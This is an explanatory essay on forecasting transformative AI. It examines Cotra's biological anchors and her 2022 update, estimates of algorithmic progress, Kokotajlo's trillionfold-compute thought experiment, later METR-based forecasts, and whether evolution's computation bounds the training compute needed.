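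gain = (a / a′)^(1/b) × C^(b′/b − 1).

If the exponents b and b′ are equal, the gain doesn't depend on compute, C, so a single yearly rate makes sense. If b′ is 20% larger than b, the gain grows by about 1.6x with every tenfold increase in compute, and by 100x over ten orders of magnitude, so a measurement on small models would badly underestimate the gain for large ones.

If the old method's error stops falling at some level, a new method that gets below that level has an infinite gain in compute efficiency, because no amount of compute would let the old method match it. This is the clearest mathematical meaning of a new paradigm, but it is hard to recognise from small experiments, since a curve that is about to flatten can look much like one that isn't.

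*Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* calls the concepts involved inherently fuzzy but still useful. It estimates that the compute needed to train a model at GPT-3's level has fallen by a factor of about 170 since the original. That already exceeds the 100x reduction that Cotra allows the short-horizon hypothesis by 2100. Matching GPT-3 is a much easier target than training a transformative model, so the comparison isn't quite fair to her, but it makes the cap look low.

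### Measured rates

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 that measured how well language models predicted standard collections of text. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is close to a 3x gain a year. Their range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so even the slowest rate in that range is faster than any rate Cotra used.

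Later estimates are higher and less certain. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the gain at about 6x a year, with a range from 1x (no progress) to 50x. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimates catch-up progress at 16x to 60x a year. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls.

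| Source of the rate | Gain per year | Halving time | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, medium-horizon hypothesis | 1.4x | 24 months | 6x |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 1.7x | 16 months | 13x |
| Ho and colleagues, language models | 2.8x | 8 months | 180x |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | 6x | 4.6 months | 7,800x |
| MIRI, catch-up progress | 16x to 60x | 2 to 3 months | 1 million to 800 million |

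The catch-up rate is the least suitable for forecasting TAI. Once a strong model exists, developers can train a smaller one on its outputs, which is much easier than reaching the same performance for the first time. A forecast of the first transformative model should use the rate at the frontier, where there is no stronger model to copy.

Ho and colleagues' rate also calls for caution, because much of the gain may come from very few changes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to trace an estimated 22,000-fold efficiency improvement between 2012 and 2023 to particular inventions. They removed important innovations from small models to measure how much efficiency each had added, and could explain a gain of less than 10x. Other innovations in the literature added less than another 10x, which left most of the improvement unexplained.

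They then trained models of different sizes and compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one step at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, as in the case where b′ is larger than b. They extrapolated this result to larger models, added estimates from other research, and accounted for a gain of about 6,930x, most of it from the switch to transformers. They concluded that small models had improved much more slowly than earlier estimates implied.

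This affects the division between R and A. The transformer dates from 2017, so its advantage is already part of the 2020 requirement. A forecaster who applies the average rate of progress from 2012 to 2023 to the years after 2020 either assumes that comparable advances will keep arriving or counts the transformer twice. But the study doesn't cover reinforcement learning or several newer changes to training, so it can't show that progress slowed after 2020.

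It also weakens the assumption that hardware and algorithms contribute separately. If a new architecture helps more at larger scales, some of its gain appears only because developers bought more compute. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* similarly warns that the efficiency gains might never have happened without the growth in compute. Multiplying the two factors is a valid way to describe past growth, but a forecaster can't assume that one would continue unchanged if the other slowed.

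If Cotra's halving times were replaced with a rate of 3x a year and the caps were left unchanged, algorithmic progress would reach the 1,000x cap for the medium-horizon hypothesis in a little over six years and the 100x cap for the short-horizon hypothesis in just over four. Counting from 2020, it would reach both by the end of 2026. The faster rate would bring the forecast dates much closer, but anyone who adopts it also has to decide whether the caps still make sense.

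### Where Davidson and Epoch AI draw the line

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model keeps Cotra's basic division, expressing the requirement in 2020 FLOP and treating later software improvements as a multiplier on physical compute. The main change is that progress depends on research effort, including research by AI systems. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that this feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, although Davidson's initial rate of algorithmic progress was about as slow as Cotra's.

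In Davidson's model, a breakthrough is a large gain in software. A forecaster doesn't have to decide whether a discovery in 2030 is a new paradigm, because either way it reduces the compute required. But every discovery must have a finite value in 2020 FLOP. If 2020 methods could never match a new one, the multiplier has no definite value, and the model can represent the change no better than Cotra's can.

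Epoch AI's Direct Approach starts from language models instead of brains. It uses the relationship between compute and prediction error to estimate how much training compute a model would need for its writing to be very hard to tell from a person's, even over long passages. It treats this estimate as an upper bound because a model might be able to do the work with less. It represents later algorithmic progress as a yearly rate. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the approach's inputs with predictions from a forecasting tournament. It lists this rate alongside spending on the largest training run in 2023 and the growth of that spending.

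The Direct Approach uses a relationship from the 2022 work on compute-optimal scaling, so its compute requirement already reflects that discovery. In Davidson's model, the same discovery raises the software multiplier. Reinforcement learning that makes a model more useful without improving its predictions of ordinary text lowers the Direct Approach's requirement only if a forecaster includes it in the yearly rate of algorithmic progress.

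The two kinds of requirement are therefore not interchangeable. Dividing a Direct Approach estimate by all the algorithmic progress since 2020 would count the gains up to about 2023 twice. At 3x a year, three years of double counting would make the requirement too low by a factor of 27.

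## How the 2022 update and other forecasters changed the weights

In August 2022, Cotra published an update that moved her median date for TAI from 2050 to 2040. She put the chance of TAI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much compute a transformative model would need. She explained which way each consideration had moved her but published no new table of weights, so any numbers given for the 2022 weights are reconstructions.

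### A lower bar for TAI

In 2020, Cotra imagined that a transformative model would need to do almost everything a remote worker can do, scientific research above all. By 2022, she thought that automating most of the work in machine learning research would be enough. If human developers would need ten years to work out how to train an AI scientist, and an AI developer made them ten times faster, the AI scientist would arrive about a year after the AI developer. The world would therefore change almost as soon as if the AI scientist had come first.

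Cotra now expected a smaller model to be enough, because one field should be easier to automate than all of them. In her formula, a model a tenth of the size takes about a sixtieth of the compute to train. She also thought AI research was unusually well suited to training on short tasks, which lowers the effective horizon length, H.

Commenters on the update questioned whether an AI developer would speed up research that much. One argued that compute, rather than labour, limits research at the frontier. Recent gains on two well-known benchmarks had come from fairly simple techniques and a great deal of computation, and replacing the human researchers would not have made the computers faster. If half the time in a research project is spent waiting for experiments to run, completely automating the other half would only double the speed. Another commenter expected automated search to find small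 improvements to architectures and training procedures, but doubted that these would add up to an AI scientist. That might take a learning algorithm far more efficient than SGD, and searching for one is much harder.

The lower bar also changes what it means for 2020 methods to be sufficient. They now only have to produce a model that can find better methods, which may then produce a model that can do science. Someone who doubts that gradient descent will ever learn as efficiently as a person could still accept a low compute requirement under this definition. Part of the fall in Cotra's estimate of R therefore comes from the changed target rather than from new evidence about deep learning.

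### Shorter horizons

Cotra had expected long horizons mainly because she thought that a transformative model would need to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently, and that training it to do so would be slow. By 2022, she had seen little evidence that this training took less compute than she had thought.

Cotra considered two possible counterexamples. Language models could pick up a task such as translation from a couple of examples, but a person who already knew both languages would also see the pattern at once, so the model was solving a problem with a very short horizon. The game-playing system EfficientZero needed only a couple of hours of experience per game, but Cotra argued that it spent those hours learning facts such as which way a paddle moves, which a person would grasp in perhaps 15 to 60 seconds. A commenter thought this comparison unfair because the person would bring years of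 experience with moving objects. Cotra would have been more impressed by a model that trained on many video games and then learned to play a new one decently within a few hours.

Cotra changed her mind because of the lower bar. A model that writes code for AI research might never need to learn a wholly new skill, since it could train on an enormous amount of code and then do similar work. Developers could add their companies' private code to public code, and even record engineers' keystrokes. She also pointed out that most of the reasoning behind a program is in some sense visible in the program itself, whereas a biology paper doesn't directly contain all the thinking and experimentation that went into it. She still expected AI to learn new skills efficiently one day, but probably after less efficient coding models had greatly accelerated research.

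This moves probability from the medium- and long-horizon hypotheses to the short-horizon one. It should also count against the genome anchor, which assumes horizons of years.

### The GPT-N anchor

Cotra also separated the possibility that training a transformative model would take about as much compute as scaling up a language model to roughly brain size. She called this "GPT-N". A language model's horizon is about one second, compared with a median of 32 seconds for the short-horizon hypothesis, so the GPT-N median should be about 32 times lower, roughly 1e30 FLOP instead of 3e31.

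The new anchor concerns the amount of compute and does not specify the method. Developers could follow the language training with reinforcement learning, as long as that stage needed far less data. Cotra thought this was the most likely way for the hypothesis to come true. She said she was giving it "significant weight" but did not state a figure.

The short range already went down to a horizon of one second, so GPT-N only concentrates probability at the end of that range that needs the least compute.

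### Confidence that deep learning scales

Cotra started with 80% confidence that 2020 methods would work if scaled up. She became modestly more confident because deep learning could have stalled between 2020 and 2022 but didn't.

The increase should be modest, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there was a 95% chance of two more years of good scaling if 2020 methods were sufficient, and a 70% chance if they weren't. The second figure is high because a sceptic who expects scaling to fail at 1e30 FLOP has little reason to be surprised by success at 1e24. Seeing those two years would raise the probability that 2020 methods were sufficient from 80% to about 84%. The extra four points would have to come from the evolution anchor and the residual.

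Progress on some benchmarks had also been much faster than forecasters predicted, and Cotra counted this as a reason for earlier dates. She was unsure how much weight to give it, because a forecast based on brains gives little indication of what a particular model should be able to do in a particular year. Other evidence pointed towards later dates. She was somewhat surprised that companies hadn't done more to commercialise language models, having expected assistants that could write emails and do simple shopping, and coding tools that excited people more than OpenAI's Codex did. Their absence suggested to her that the models were less impressive than they looked, or that it was hard to turn their abilities into economic value.

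### Changes that left the weights alone

Two of the changes brought the dates closer without affecting R. Cotra found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated. She also thought a model in which progress depends on investment in research would improve on her simple trend lines for hardware and algorithms. If early AI products made money, investment would probably grow faster than it had in the past, and AI systems might do some of the research.

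### Why the Chinchilla result made her forecast later

DeepMind's 2022 work on compute-optimal scaling, usually called Chinchilla after the model DeepMind trained, implied that the number of training examples should grow in direct proportion to P, the number of parameters, rather than as P^0.8. Because Cotra bases her estimate of P on the brain, she counted the extra data as a reason for later dates.

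The roughly tenfold increase for a brain-sized model applies equally to all three neural network hypotheses. The genome anchor's estimate hardly changes, because the old formula already gave its small network almost 30 examples per parameter, more than the 20 or so that Chinchilla recommends. The lifetime and evolution anchors don't use the formula. So the result changes the estimates for three hypotheses without changing how much weight any of them should get.

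Commenters found it odd that a more efficient way to train models should delay TAI. One argued that the old scaling law was still correct and developers could keep using it, so a better one could only help. Another explained that the effect on compute depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. Chinchilla reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, by roughly a factor of three for a model equivalent to GPT-3, but compute-optimal training of a model with a given number of parameters takes more data, and so more compute, than before.

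The first commenter then asked why anyone would fix the number of parameters, since brains have limits that machines don't. An animal can double its training data only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, so a brain may be much larger than the network that needs the least compute to reach the same abilities. Other commenters disagreed. If evolution counts as part of the brain's training, data was plentiful and natural selection had to limit brain size instead. A larger network also learns more from each example, which a transformative model may need.

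The objection is right about R itself. R is the least compute that would produce TAI, so discovering a method that needs less compute can't raise it. Cotra's estimate of R could still have been too low, if a brain-sized network needs more data than she thought to match a brain. But Chinchilla is good evidence of that only if human brains get about as much data as is optimal for their size, and there is no particular reason to believe they do. Her original use of the scaling law has the same weakness. In any case, she thought the reasons for later dates were much weaker than the reasons for earlier ones.

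### An illustration of the new weights

As a made-up example of a shift towards short horizons, the short-horizon hypothesis might gain 15 percentage points, 10 from the medium-horizon hypothesis and 5 from the long-horizon one.

| Hypothesis | 2020 weight | Illustrative weight | 2020 cumulative | Illustrative cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | 20% | 35% | 25% | 40% |
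| Genome anchor | 10% | 10% | 35% | 50% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 30% | 20% | 65% | 70% |
| Long-horizon neural network | 15% | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Evolution anchor | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Larger than any hypothesis predicts | 10% | 10% | 100% | 100% |

The 80% and 90% totals don't change. Someone could make this whole shift without becoming any more confident that deep learning would eventually work.

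Treating each hypothesis as a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, makes the effect on R easier to estimate. The median of the mixture then falls by about one order of magnitude, from 7e34 to 8e33 FLOP, and the chance that R is below 1e32 FLOP rises from 22% to 30%. If the 15 points instead go to a separate GPT-N anchor at 1e30 FLOP, that chance rises to 34%.

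In Cotra's 2020 model, hardware prices halve every 2.5 years, and algorithmic progress at first halves the medium-horizon compute requirement every two years. Together, they make up one order of magnitude in about four years, but cheaper hardware alone would take about eight if algorithmic progress has levelled off. A shift of this size could therefore explain a large part of the ten-year change in her median. The correction to hardware prices is nearly as large, however, so we can't tell from the dates alone how far she moved the weights.

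### The threefold update for 2036

Cotra summarised the change for 2036 as a likelihood ratio of about three. In 2020, she gave a 15% chance of TAI by 2036, or odds of about 0.18 (0.15/0.85). In 2022, she gave 35%, or odds of about 0.54 (0.35/0.65), which is 3.05 times as high. She took this to mean that everything she had seen and worked out since 2020 was three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. The same calculation for 2050, where her probability rose from 50% to 60%, gives a ratio of only 1.5.

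The interpretation works only if both probabilities refer to the same event. Cotra had adopted a less demanding definition of TAI in the meantime, which would raise her probability even without new evidence. The ratio correctly describes how far her odds moved, but it overstates how much she had learned about AI.

Several commenters noticed that Cotra's new probabilities rose unevenly. She mentioned a 10% chance of TAI by about 2026, which leaves only 5% for the four years to 2030, followed by 20% for the next six. After 2040, the rate drops to 1% a year. She agreed that the numbers might shift with more reflection, but she defended the general shape. She argued that spending on training was growing quickly from a low base and couldn't do so forever, so TAI was more likely to arrive in a given year of the boom than in a year after it. A commenter replied that this was reasonable, but that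 nobody could know the slowdown would come around 2040.

Cotra warned that the numbers were volatile. She suspected she was updating too slowly, because a large change would make her earlier judgement look bad. But most of her social circle already expected TAI soon, and she spent far more time picturing fast progress than slow.

### A trillion times more compute

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) had already argued directly for moving the weights much further. After trying different settings in Cotra's spreadsheet, Kokotajlo found that he disagreed with her most about the distribution of R. So that people could debate it without reading her report, he imagined a "Compute Fairy" that makes every computer a trillion times faster in 2016. Over the next five years, DeepMind trains something with 1e35 FLOP instead of AlphaStar with 1e23, and OpenAI does the same in place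 of GPT-3. He asked what people could build in that world, and then how likely some of it was to be transformative.

He gave five examples of what they might build, including OmegaStar, a vastly larger successor to AlphaStar, and Crystal Nights, an attempt to evolve intelligent creatures in a simulated world. He mostly left readers to judge by intuition whether such projects would succeed, and later explained that his real argument was an extrapolation of existing scaling trends to that size.

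Kokotajlo thought it very likely that 12 orders of magnitude more compute would be enough. In the discussion of his post, he was surprised that some people put the chance below 80%, and he used 10% as the chance that it would take more. By contrast, Cotra's weights put only a little over half of the probability below 1e35 FLOP. Kokotajlo also listed ways he could be wrong. For instance, the scaling laws might break, as they arguably had for LSTMs.

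One reviewer objected that the examples were designed for a trillionfold increase (12 OOMs), so they gave no reason to think that a much smaller one would be enough. Someone convinced by them might put all the extra probability just below 12 OOMs, a level developers couldn't reach for decades. Kokotajlo replied that someone who rules out most of the cases above 12 OOMs should spread that probability over all the remaining cases, in proportion to how likely they already were. He also asked critics whether a version of OmegaStar with only 6 extra OOMs was much less likely to work.

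His rule is correct if the examples equally support every value of R below the line. The table applies it to Cotra's distribution, using the same approximation as before, and compares the result with the other illustrations.

| Distribution | R below 1e30 FLOP | R below 1e32 | R below 1e35 | Median R (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 weights | 10% | 22% | 51% | 7e34 |
| 15 points moved to short horizons | 13% | 30% | 59% | 8e33 |
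| 15 points moved to GPT-N | 17% | 34% | 60% | 6e33 |
| 90% of the probability below 1e35 | 17% | 39% | 90% | 5e32 |

The last row moves the median by about two orders of magnitude without any argument about horizons. All of the change comes from confidence that 2020 methods would work at 1e35 FLOP, and the examples do little to support that confidence. Another reviewer complained that numbers such as a hundred million model evaluations sound impressive, but nobody knows what abilities they would produce. The thought experiment can help two people find where they disagree, but it can't settle who is right. Kokotajlo later recalled getting a median date of around 2030 when he changed Cotra's settings to ones he found more plausible.

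*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues instead for a later and more uncertain forecast than Cotra's. It concludes that her model barely narrows the range of dates that many people interested in the subject already expected before 2020.

### Cotra's forecasts after 2022

Cotra's later forecasts continued to get shorter, but they mostly concern other milestones. In *AI Timelines*, a November 2023 dialogue, she gave a median of 13 years until AI could automate 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave 4 years, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI gave 40. Each of the three had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question.

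In a later online comment, she put a 25% chance on reaching another milestone by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032. Her 2020 model had given about 5% for the first date and 9% to 11% for the second. The later probabilities are roughly five times as high, but the gap doesn't precisely measure how much she changed her mind. The new milestone was substantially easier than TAI, so it would be expected sooner. But the 2020 figures were for when someone could afford the training run, and a finished model would have come later.

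In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that by the early 2030s AI would probably outperform the best human experts at every task they can do remotely. She expected weaker systems to have changed the world noticeably before then. She was less bullish than some people in business. When the moderator of a panel on the future of AI asked if AI would probably be able to do everything humans can by 2030, seven or eight people raised their hands, but she didn't. Most of the panel then predicted that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade, so she suspected that they had understood the question to mean something much milder than she had.

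By 2026, Cotra was working at METR and forecasting from the length of the software tasks that models could complete. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited her January prediction that the longest 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 12-hour estimate was very noisy, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but she already thought her forecast had been much too conservative.

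Kokotajlo has also turned to similar evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Quickly, There's No Time* describes a further round of revisions after a METR report. It puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate.

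These milestones resemble the lower bar that Cotra adopted in 2022, but the forecasts don't divide probability among biological hypotheses. A milestone also counts as reached whatever methods developers are using at the time. A model that automates AI research in 2028 would show that R was low only if its methods were within a few years' reach in 2020 and most of the gain since then came from more compute.

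## Is evolution's computation an upper bound?

Cotra's 90% for the evolution anchor or something cheaper draws on an argument much older than her forecast. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that intelligent animals should make engineers confident of building intelligence themselves, just as birds and insects had shown that flight was possible. Applied to training compute, the argument runs as follows:

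1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. The nervous systems involved performed about N operations. (Cotra's estimate of N is 1e41.)
3. A search that people design can be at least as efficient as natural selection.
4. So N operations would be enough to produce human-level intelligence.

The conclusion also depends on three assumptions that are not in the list: that evolution was likely to succeed with those resources, that researchers will have somewhere to run their search, and that human-level intelligence is enough for TAI.

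Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of the argument. The first is only that intelligence can't be extremely hard to engineer, since a blind process produced it. The second is that people could rerun evolution on fast enough computers. Cotra's anchor combines the two, taking its amount of computation from evolution but allowing researchers to use any method that works.

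### Counting the operations

Cotra counts nematodes and gets 1e25 FLOP/s for all of them together. Shulman and Bostrom count neurons, starting with insects. About 1e19 insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly (1e5), there would be 1e24 insect neurons. They multiply this by ten to include other animals, which gives 1e25 neurons. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s to run, so the total would be 1e28 FLOP/s, a thousand times Cotra's figure.

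However, the fruit fly was a deliberately high choice, and most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons. With 3,000 neurons each, the insects would together perform about 3e25 FLOP/s, close to Cotra's estimate.

The level of detail matters far more than the choice of animal. An electrically realistic model of a neuron takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s, and a more detailed one could take 10,000 times as much. Models that treat groups of neurons as units might take only 1 FLOP/s per neuron. For 1e25 neurons over a billion years, these choices give totals from 3e41 to 4e51 FLOP. (Shulman and Bostrom print a range of 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP/s for a simulation that finishes in one year. The top agrees with their inputs, but the bottom is about a thousand times too low.)

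Cotra's 1e41 is just below the bottom of that range. This is a fair choice if a designed network needs to reproduce only the broad behaviour of neurons, not their chemistry. If the chemistry matters, both this count and her estimate for the human brain could be many orders of magnitude too low.

### Simulating the world around the neurons

Neurons respond to their surroundings, which evolution didn't have to simulate. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, points out that a program learning to play Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its own network. Someone rerunning evolution would likewise have to simulate a world. Sempere doesn't know how detailed that world would have to be, but suggests a range from Minecraft, which needs about 5e11 FLOP/s, to a whole planet simulated as finely as meteorologists simulate the atmosphere. For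 the atmosphere alone, he cites a supercomputer that performs 6e16 FLOP/s.

Even that supercomputer would perform only about 2e33 FLOP in a billion years, which is negligible next to 1e41. But it would be simulating one coarse world shared by 1e21 animals. Simulating the world would add significantly to the total computation only if it required fine detail around each animal.

In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Sempere's post, a commenter calculated that using 4e24 FLOP per simulated second for the environment would take less than half as much computation as simulating the neurons. This would provide nearly 1e12 FLOP/s, about the power of a good graphics card, for every 10-by-10-metre square of the Earth's surface, but only 4,000 FLOP/s per nematode if it were divided among them. Giving every worm 1e11 FLOP/s would raise the total to about 1e48 FLOP. The commenter doubted that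 worms needed that much detail and would have reserved it for larger animals. Sempere replied that dividing the world into squares might not work so neatly, since things move between squares.

Cotra's training formula has no term for the environment. In a passage quoted in the same discussion, she argues that text, images and video take almost no computation to present to a model, and that game-playing agents use roughly as much computation as the games they play. If that ratio held for evolution, the environment would only double the total. Critics thought this assumption was much easier to defend for models that train on text than for a rerun of natural selection.

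Another commenter noted that the compute needed to simulate worlds may not fall as quickly as the compute needed for learning algorithms. This could matter a great deal later in the century. In Cotra's model, better algorithms bring the evolution anchor down to 1e36 FLOP by 2100. But if simulating the world takes 4e40 FLOP and better algorithms don't reduce that, the total is still about 4e40 FLOP, and the simulation, which hardly affected the total in 2020, accounts for nearly all of it.

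Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a close copy of nature is the best environment for evolving intelligence. An artificial environment could reward abstract reasoning directly, and engineers can skip much of what evolution had to discover. For example, computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell.

### What the Ahuja and Schmidt review found

Ahuja and Schmidt collected the main criticisms of the evolution anchor and recorded how far each would move it. Their review is a draft from a two-month mentorship project, and some of its figures are very rough. The changes below are alternatives, so they can't be added together.

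| Proposed change | Resulting estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Add the cost of running Minecraft or an atmospheric simulation for a billion years | Still 1e41 |
| Calculate from the energy that reaches the Earth | 1e45 |
| Allow for evolution having been lucky | 1e41 to 1e47 |
| Simulate living things and their environment atom by atom | 1e60 |
| Simulate bodies, and search all the brain designs open to evolution | Higher, with no figure |
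| Allow for the inefficiency of evolutionary algorithms | Lower, with no figure; the anchor's weight falls to 3% |

The figure of 1e60 assumes 1e10 people with 1e28 atoms each, 1 FLOP per atom per second, and a factor of a million for everything else, over 1e16 seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt think 1 FLOP per atom per second is far too low and the factor of a million is arbitrary. They also doubt that every atom in a person helped to produce intelligence. They distinguish the computation evolution actually used from the computation people would need for a similar search, and simulating history atom by atom seems a poor guide to how much people would need.

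They had planned to improve on Sempere's estimate for the environment, but gave up after about 20 hours, partly because they couldn't find a principled way to choose the simplest adequate world. Any such choice would also replace what evolution did with a guess about which parts of the environment it didn't need.

The estimate based on energy comes from Ege Erdil. It uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information:

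E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. The Earth's energy budget is about 4e24 joules a year. At 3 kelvin, that would be enough to erase about 1e47 bits. Erdil then makes four reductions:

- two or three OOMs because each FLOP probably took 100 to 1,000 erasures
- four or five because real systems work far above the minimum energy
- two or three because most of the energy didn't go into evolution
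- two because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin rather than 3

This leaves roughly 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt replace the theoretical minimum with the energy a person uses per FLOP. Their upper bound is 1.67e40 FLOP if they count all the food a person eats and 6.07e40 if they count only the energy the brain uses. Both bounds are slightly below Cotra's estimate. Their best guesses are much lower, at about 2e37 and 9e37.

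The comparison with people can't explain these low figures by itself. A person uses roughly 100 watts, so a brain that performs 1e15 FLOP/s gets about 1e13 FLOP from each joule of food. At that rate, a billion years of the Earth's energy would yield 4e46 FLOP, over two million times their bound. Most of the reduction must therefore come from assumptions about how little of the energy went into anything like computation. Those assumptions are far less certain than the energy budget, so the close agreement with 1e41 only weakly supports Cotra's figure.

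We also can't determine the resources needed to simulate a process from the energy the process used. Ahuja and Schmidt note that a computer may use more energy to simulate a process than the process itself did.

### Was evolution lucky?

Intelligence evolved on Earth, but it may have failed to evolve on a vast number of similar planets. We could only find ourselves on a planet where it did evolve. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

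Suppose a billion planets have life and two hypotheses seem equally likely. On the first, intelligence evolves easily and appears on half of the planets, which makes 500 million civilisations. On the second, it is hard to evolve and appears on one planet in a million, which makes 1,000. An astronomer who picked a planet at random and found intelligence there should favour the first hypothesis by 500,000 to 1. But we didn't pick Earth at random, and on both hypotheses every civilisation finds that evolution succeeded on its own planet.

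Philosophers disagree about what to conclude. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were a random member of the observers who actually exist. If we compare ourselves only with other evolved civilisations, the odds in the example stay even. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers like us, and the odds return to 500,000 to 1. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the second assumption supports easy evolution almost regardless of the biological evidence, which some people will find objectionable.

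If the hard hypothesis is true, one rerun of Earth's history would almost certainly fail. Researchers would need to run about a million separate copies on average, or 1e47 FLOP, before one succeeded. Erdil raises this problem in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* and adds that, in an infinite universe, there may be no limit to how lucky we were.

John Schulman replied that one long search is much more useful than many short ones. Erdil then estimated the difference using a model of Robin Hanson's. In this model, intelligence requires n "hard steps", each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all in time T is roughly proportional to Tⁿ. If the chance on a typical planet is 1e-20, a search has to run about 10^(20/n) times as long to have a good chance of success. That is a factor of 100 for ten steps, about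 2,000 for six, about 5 million for three and 1e20 for one.

Timing gives some evidence about n, the number of hard steps. When a planet completes all its hard steps, they tend to be spread fairly evenly over its habitable period, with a gap of similar length at the end. Earth will probably remain habitable for another 1.1 billion years, out of a total of about 5.5 billion. With seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of successful planets would finish this early, and the share falls with each additional step, so hundreds of steps are very unlikely. The same model implies that at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

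The physicist Brandon Carter infers from the timing of our evolution that intelligent life rarely evolves on any one planet. Evolution took most of the Earth's habitable period to produce us. There is no obvious reason for the time this typically takes to match a planet's lifetime, and if it were much shorter, we would probably have appeared earlier. Carter concludes that it is probably much longer.

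Carter's argument doesn't establish which steps toward intelligence were improbable. If the improbable step was the origin of life, the compute bound is unaffected, because training a model doesn't require repeating that step. Luck could make the bound too low only if it came after the first neurons appeared.

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability, helps answer this question. The selection effect guarantees that every ability necessary for human intelligence evolved among our own ancestors, but not that similar abilities evolved anywhere else. Yet our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses have since developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows separated from our line about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to reach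 a bucket of food without being trained to. Getting from a very simple nervous system to this level apparently doesn't take extraordinary luck.

Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons for caution:

- Octopus or crow brains may work in a way that doesn't extend to human-level thought, just as a chess program can't easily take up other work.
- All these animals inherited their nervous systems from the same ancestor. Something obscure in it may have been both necessary and very improbable.
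- No other surviving species has reached human-level intelligence. This isn't strong evidence that the last stage is hard, however, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following.

In slides on the same problem, Shulman lists possibilities that the animal evidence leaves open: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, there may be a hard step between crows and people, or their common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible brain. Convergent evolution makes it less likely that a large correction for luck is needed, but it doesn't justify leaving the correction out.

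### A search needs somewhere to run

Cotra's 90% is conditional on researchers having the data and environments they need. Turning the bound into a date also requires estimating how likely this condition is to be met. If, to use invented numbers, 1e41 FLOP had a 90% chance of being enough in a suitable environment, and developers had a 70% chance of building one by the time they could afford the compute, the chance of success at that point would be 63%.

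Recorded data is only a partial substitute, because an animal can try something and see what happens, whereas a recording would have to contain the result of every action the animal might take. Physical robots would solve this problem, but Shulman and Bostrom estimate that robots might take millions of years to repeat important evolutionary developments. Simulations can run faster, but each generation can still start only after the one before it. One participant in the forum discussion guessed that such delays could stretch the whole computation to dozens of years or more.

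Developers can avoid much of this if ordinary text and abstract worlds that take little compute to simulate are enough, which Cotra thinks is likely. But evolution's success is weaker evidence that a training run will work the more the run differs from evolution, and training a model on text for 1e41 FLOP has no precedent in nature.

### Why the ceiling may be generous

There is still a strong case that a designed search could be more efficient than evolution. Natural selection favored intelligence only where it helped animals reproduce. Brains use energy and delay maturity, so a cleverer animal often leaves no more offspring than a duller one, particularly where most animals die young. Much of evolution also went into unrelated contests, such as the one between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring, and evolution could remain stuck with a poor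 design that an engineer would notice and abandon.

Cotra's points about oversized populations and noisy fitness signals are also relevant to whether evolution's computation is an upper bound. For example, suppose that good learners survive 51% of the time and ordinary ones 50%. Comparing their survival rates would take about 20,000 animals in each group before the difference reached twice its standard error. If a direct test of learning separated the groups by one standard deviation, eight animals in each would be enough, reducing the number of trials by a factor of 2,500, or more than three OOMs.

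Shulman and Bostrom expect improvements like these to reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, but they see no good way to estimate how many. They say it could be 5, 10 or 25.

AlphaStar's training run used a hundredth of a second's worth of evolution's computation, which seems to offer a measurement. Ahuja and Schmidt make the same comparison with GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1e25 FLOP, about two seconds of nematode activity, and GPT-4 can clearly do more than a nematode.

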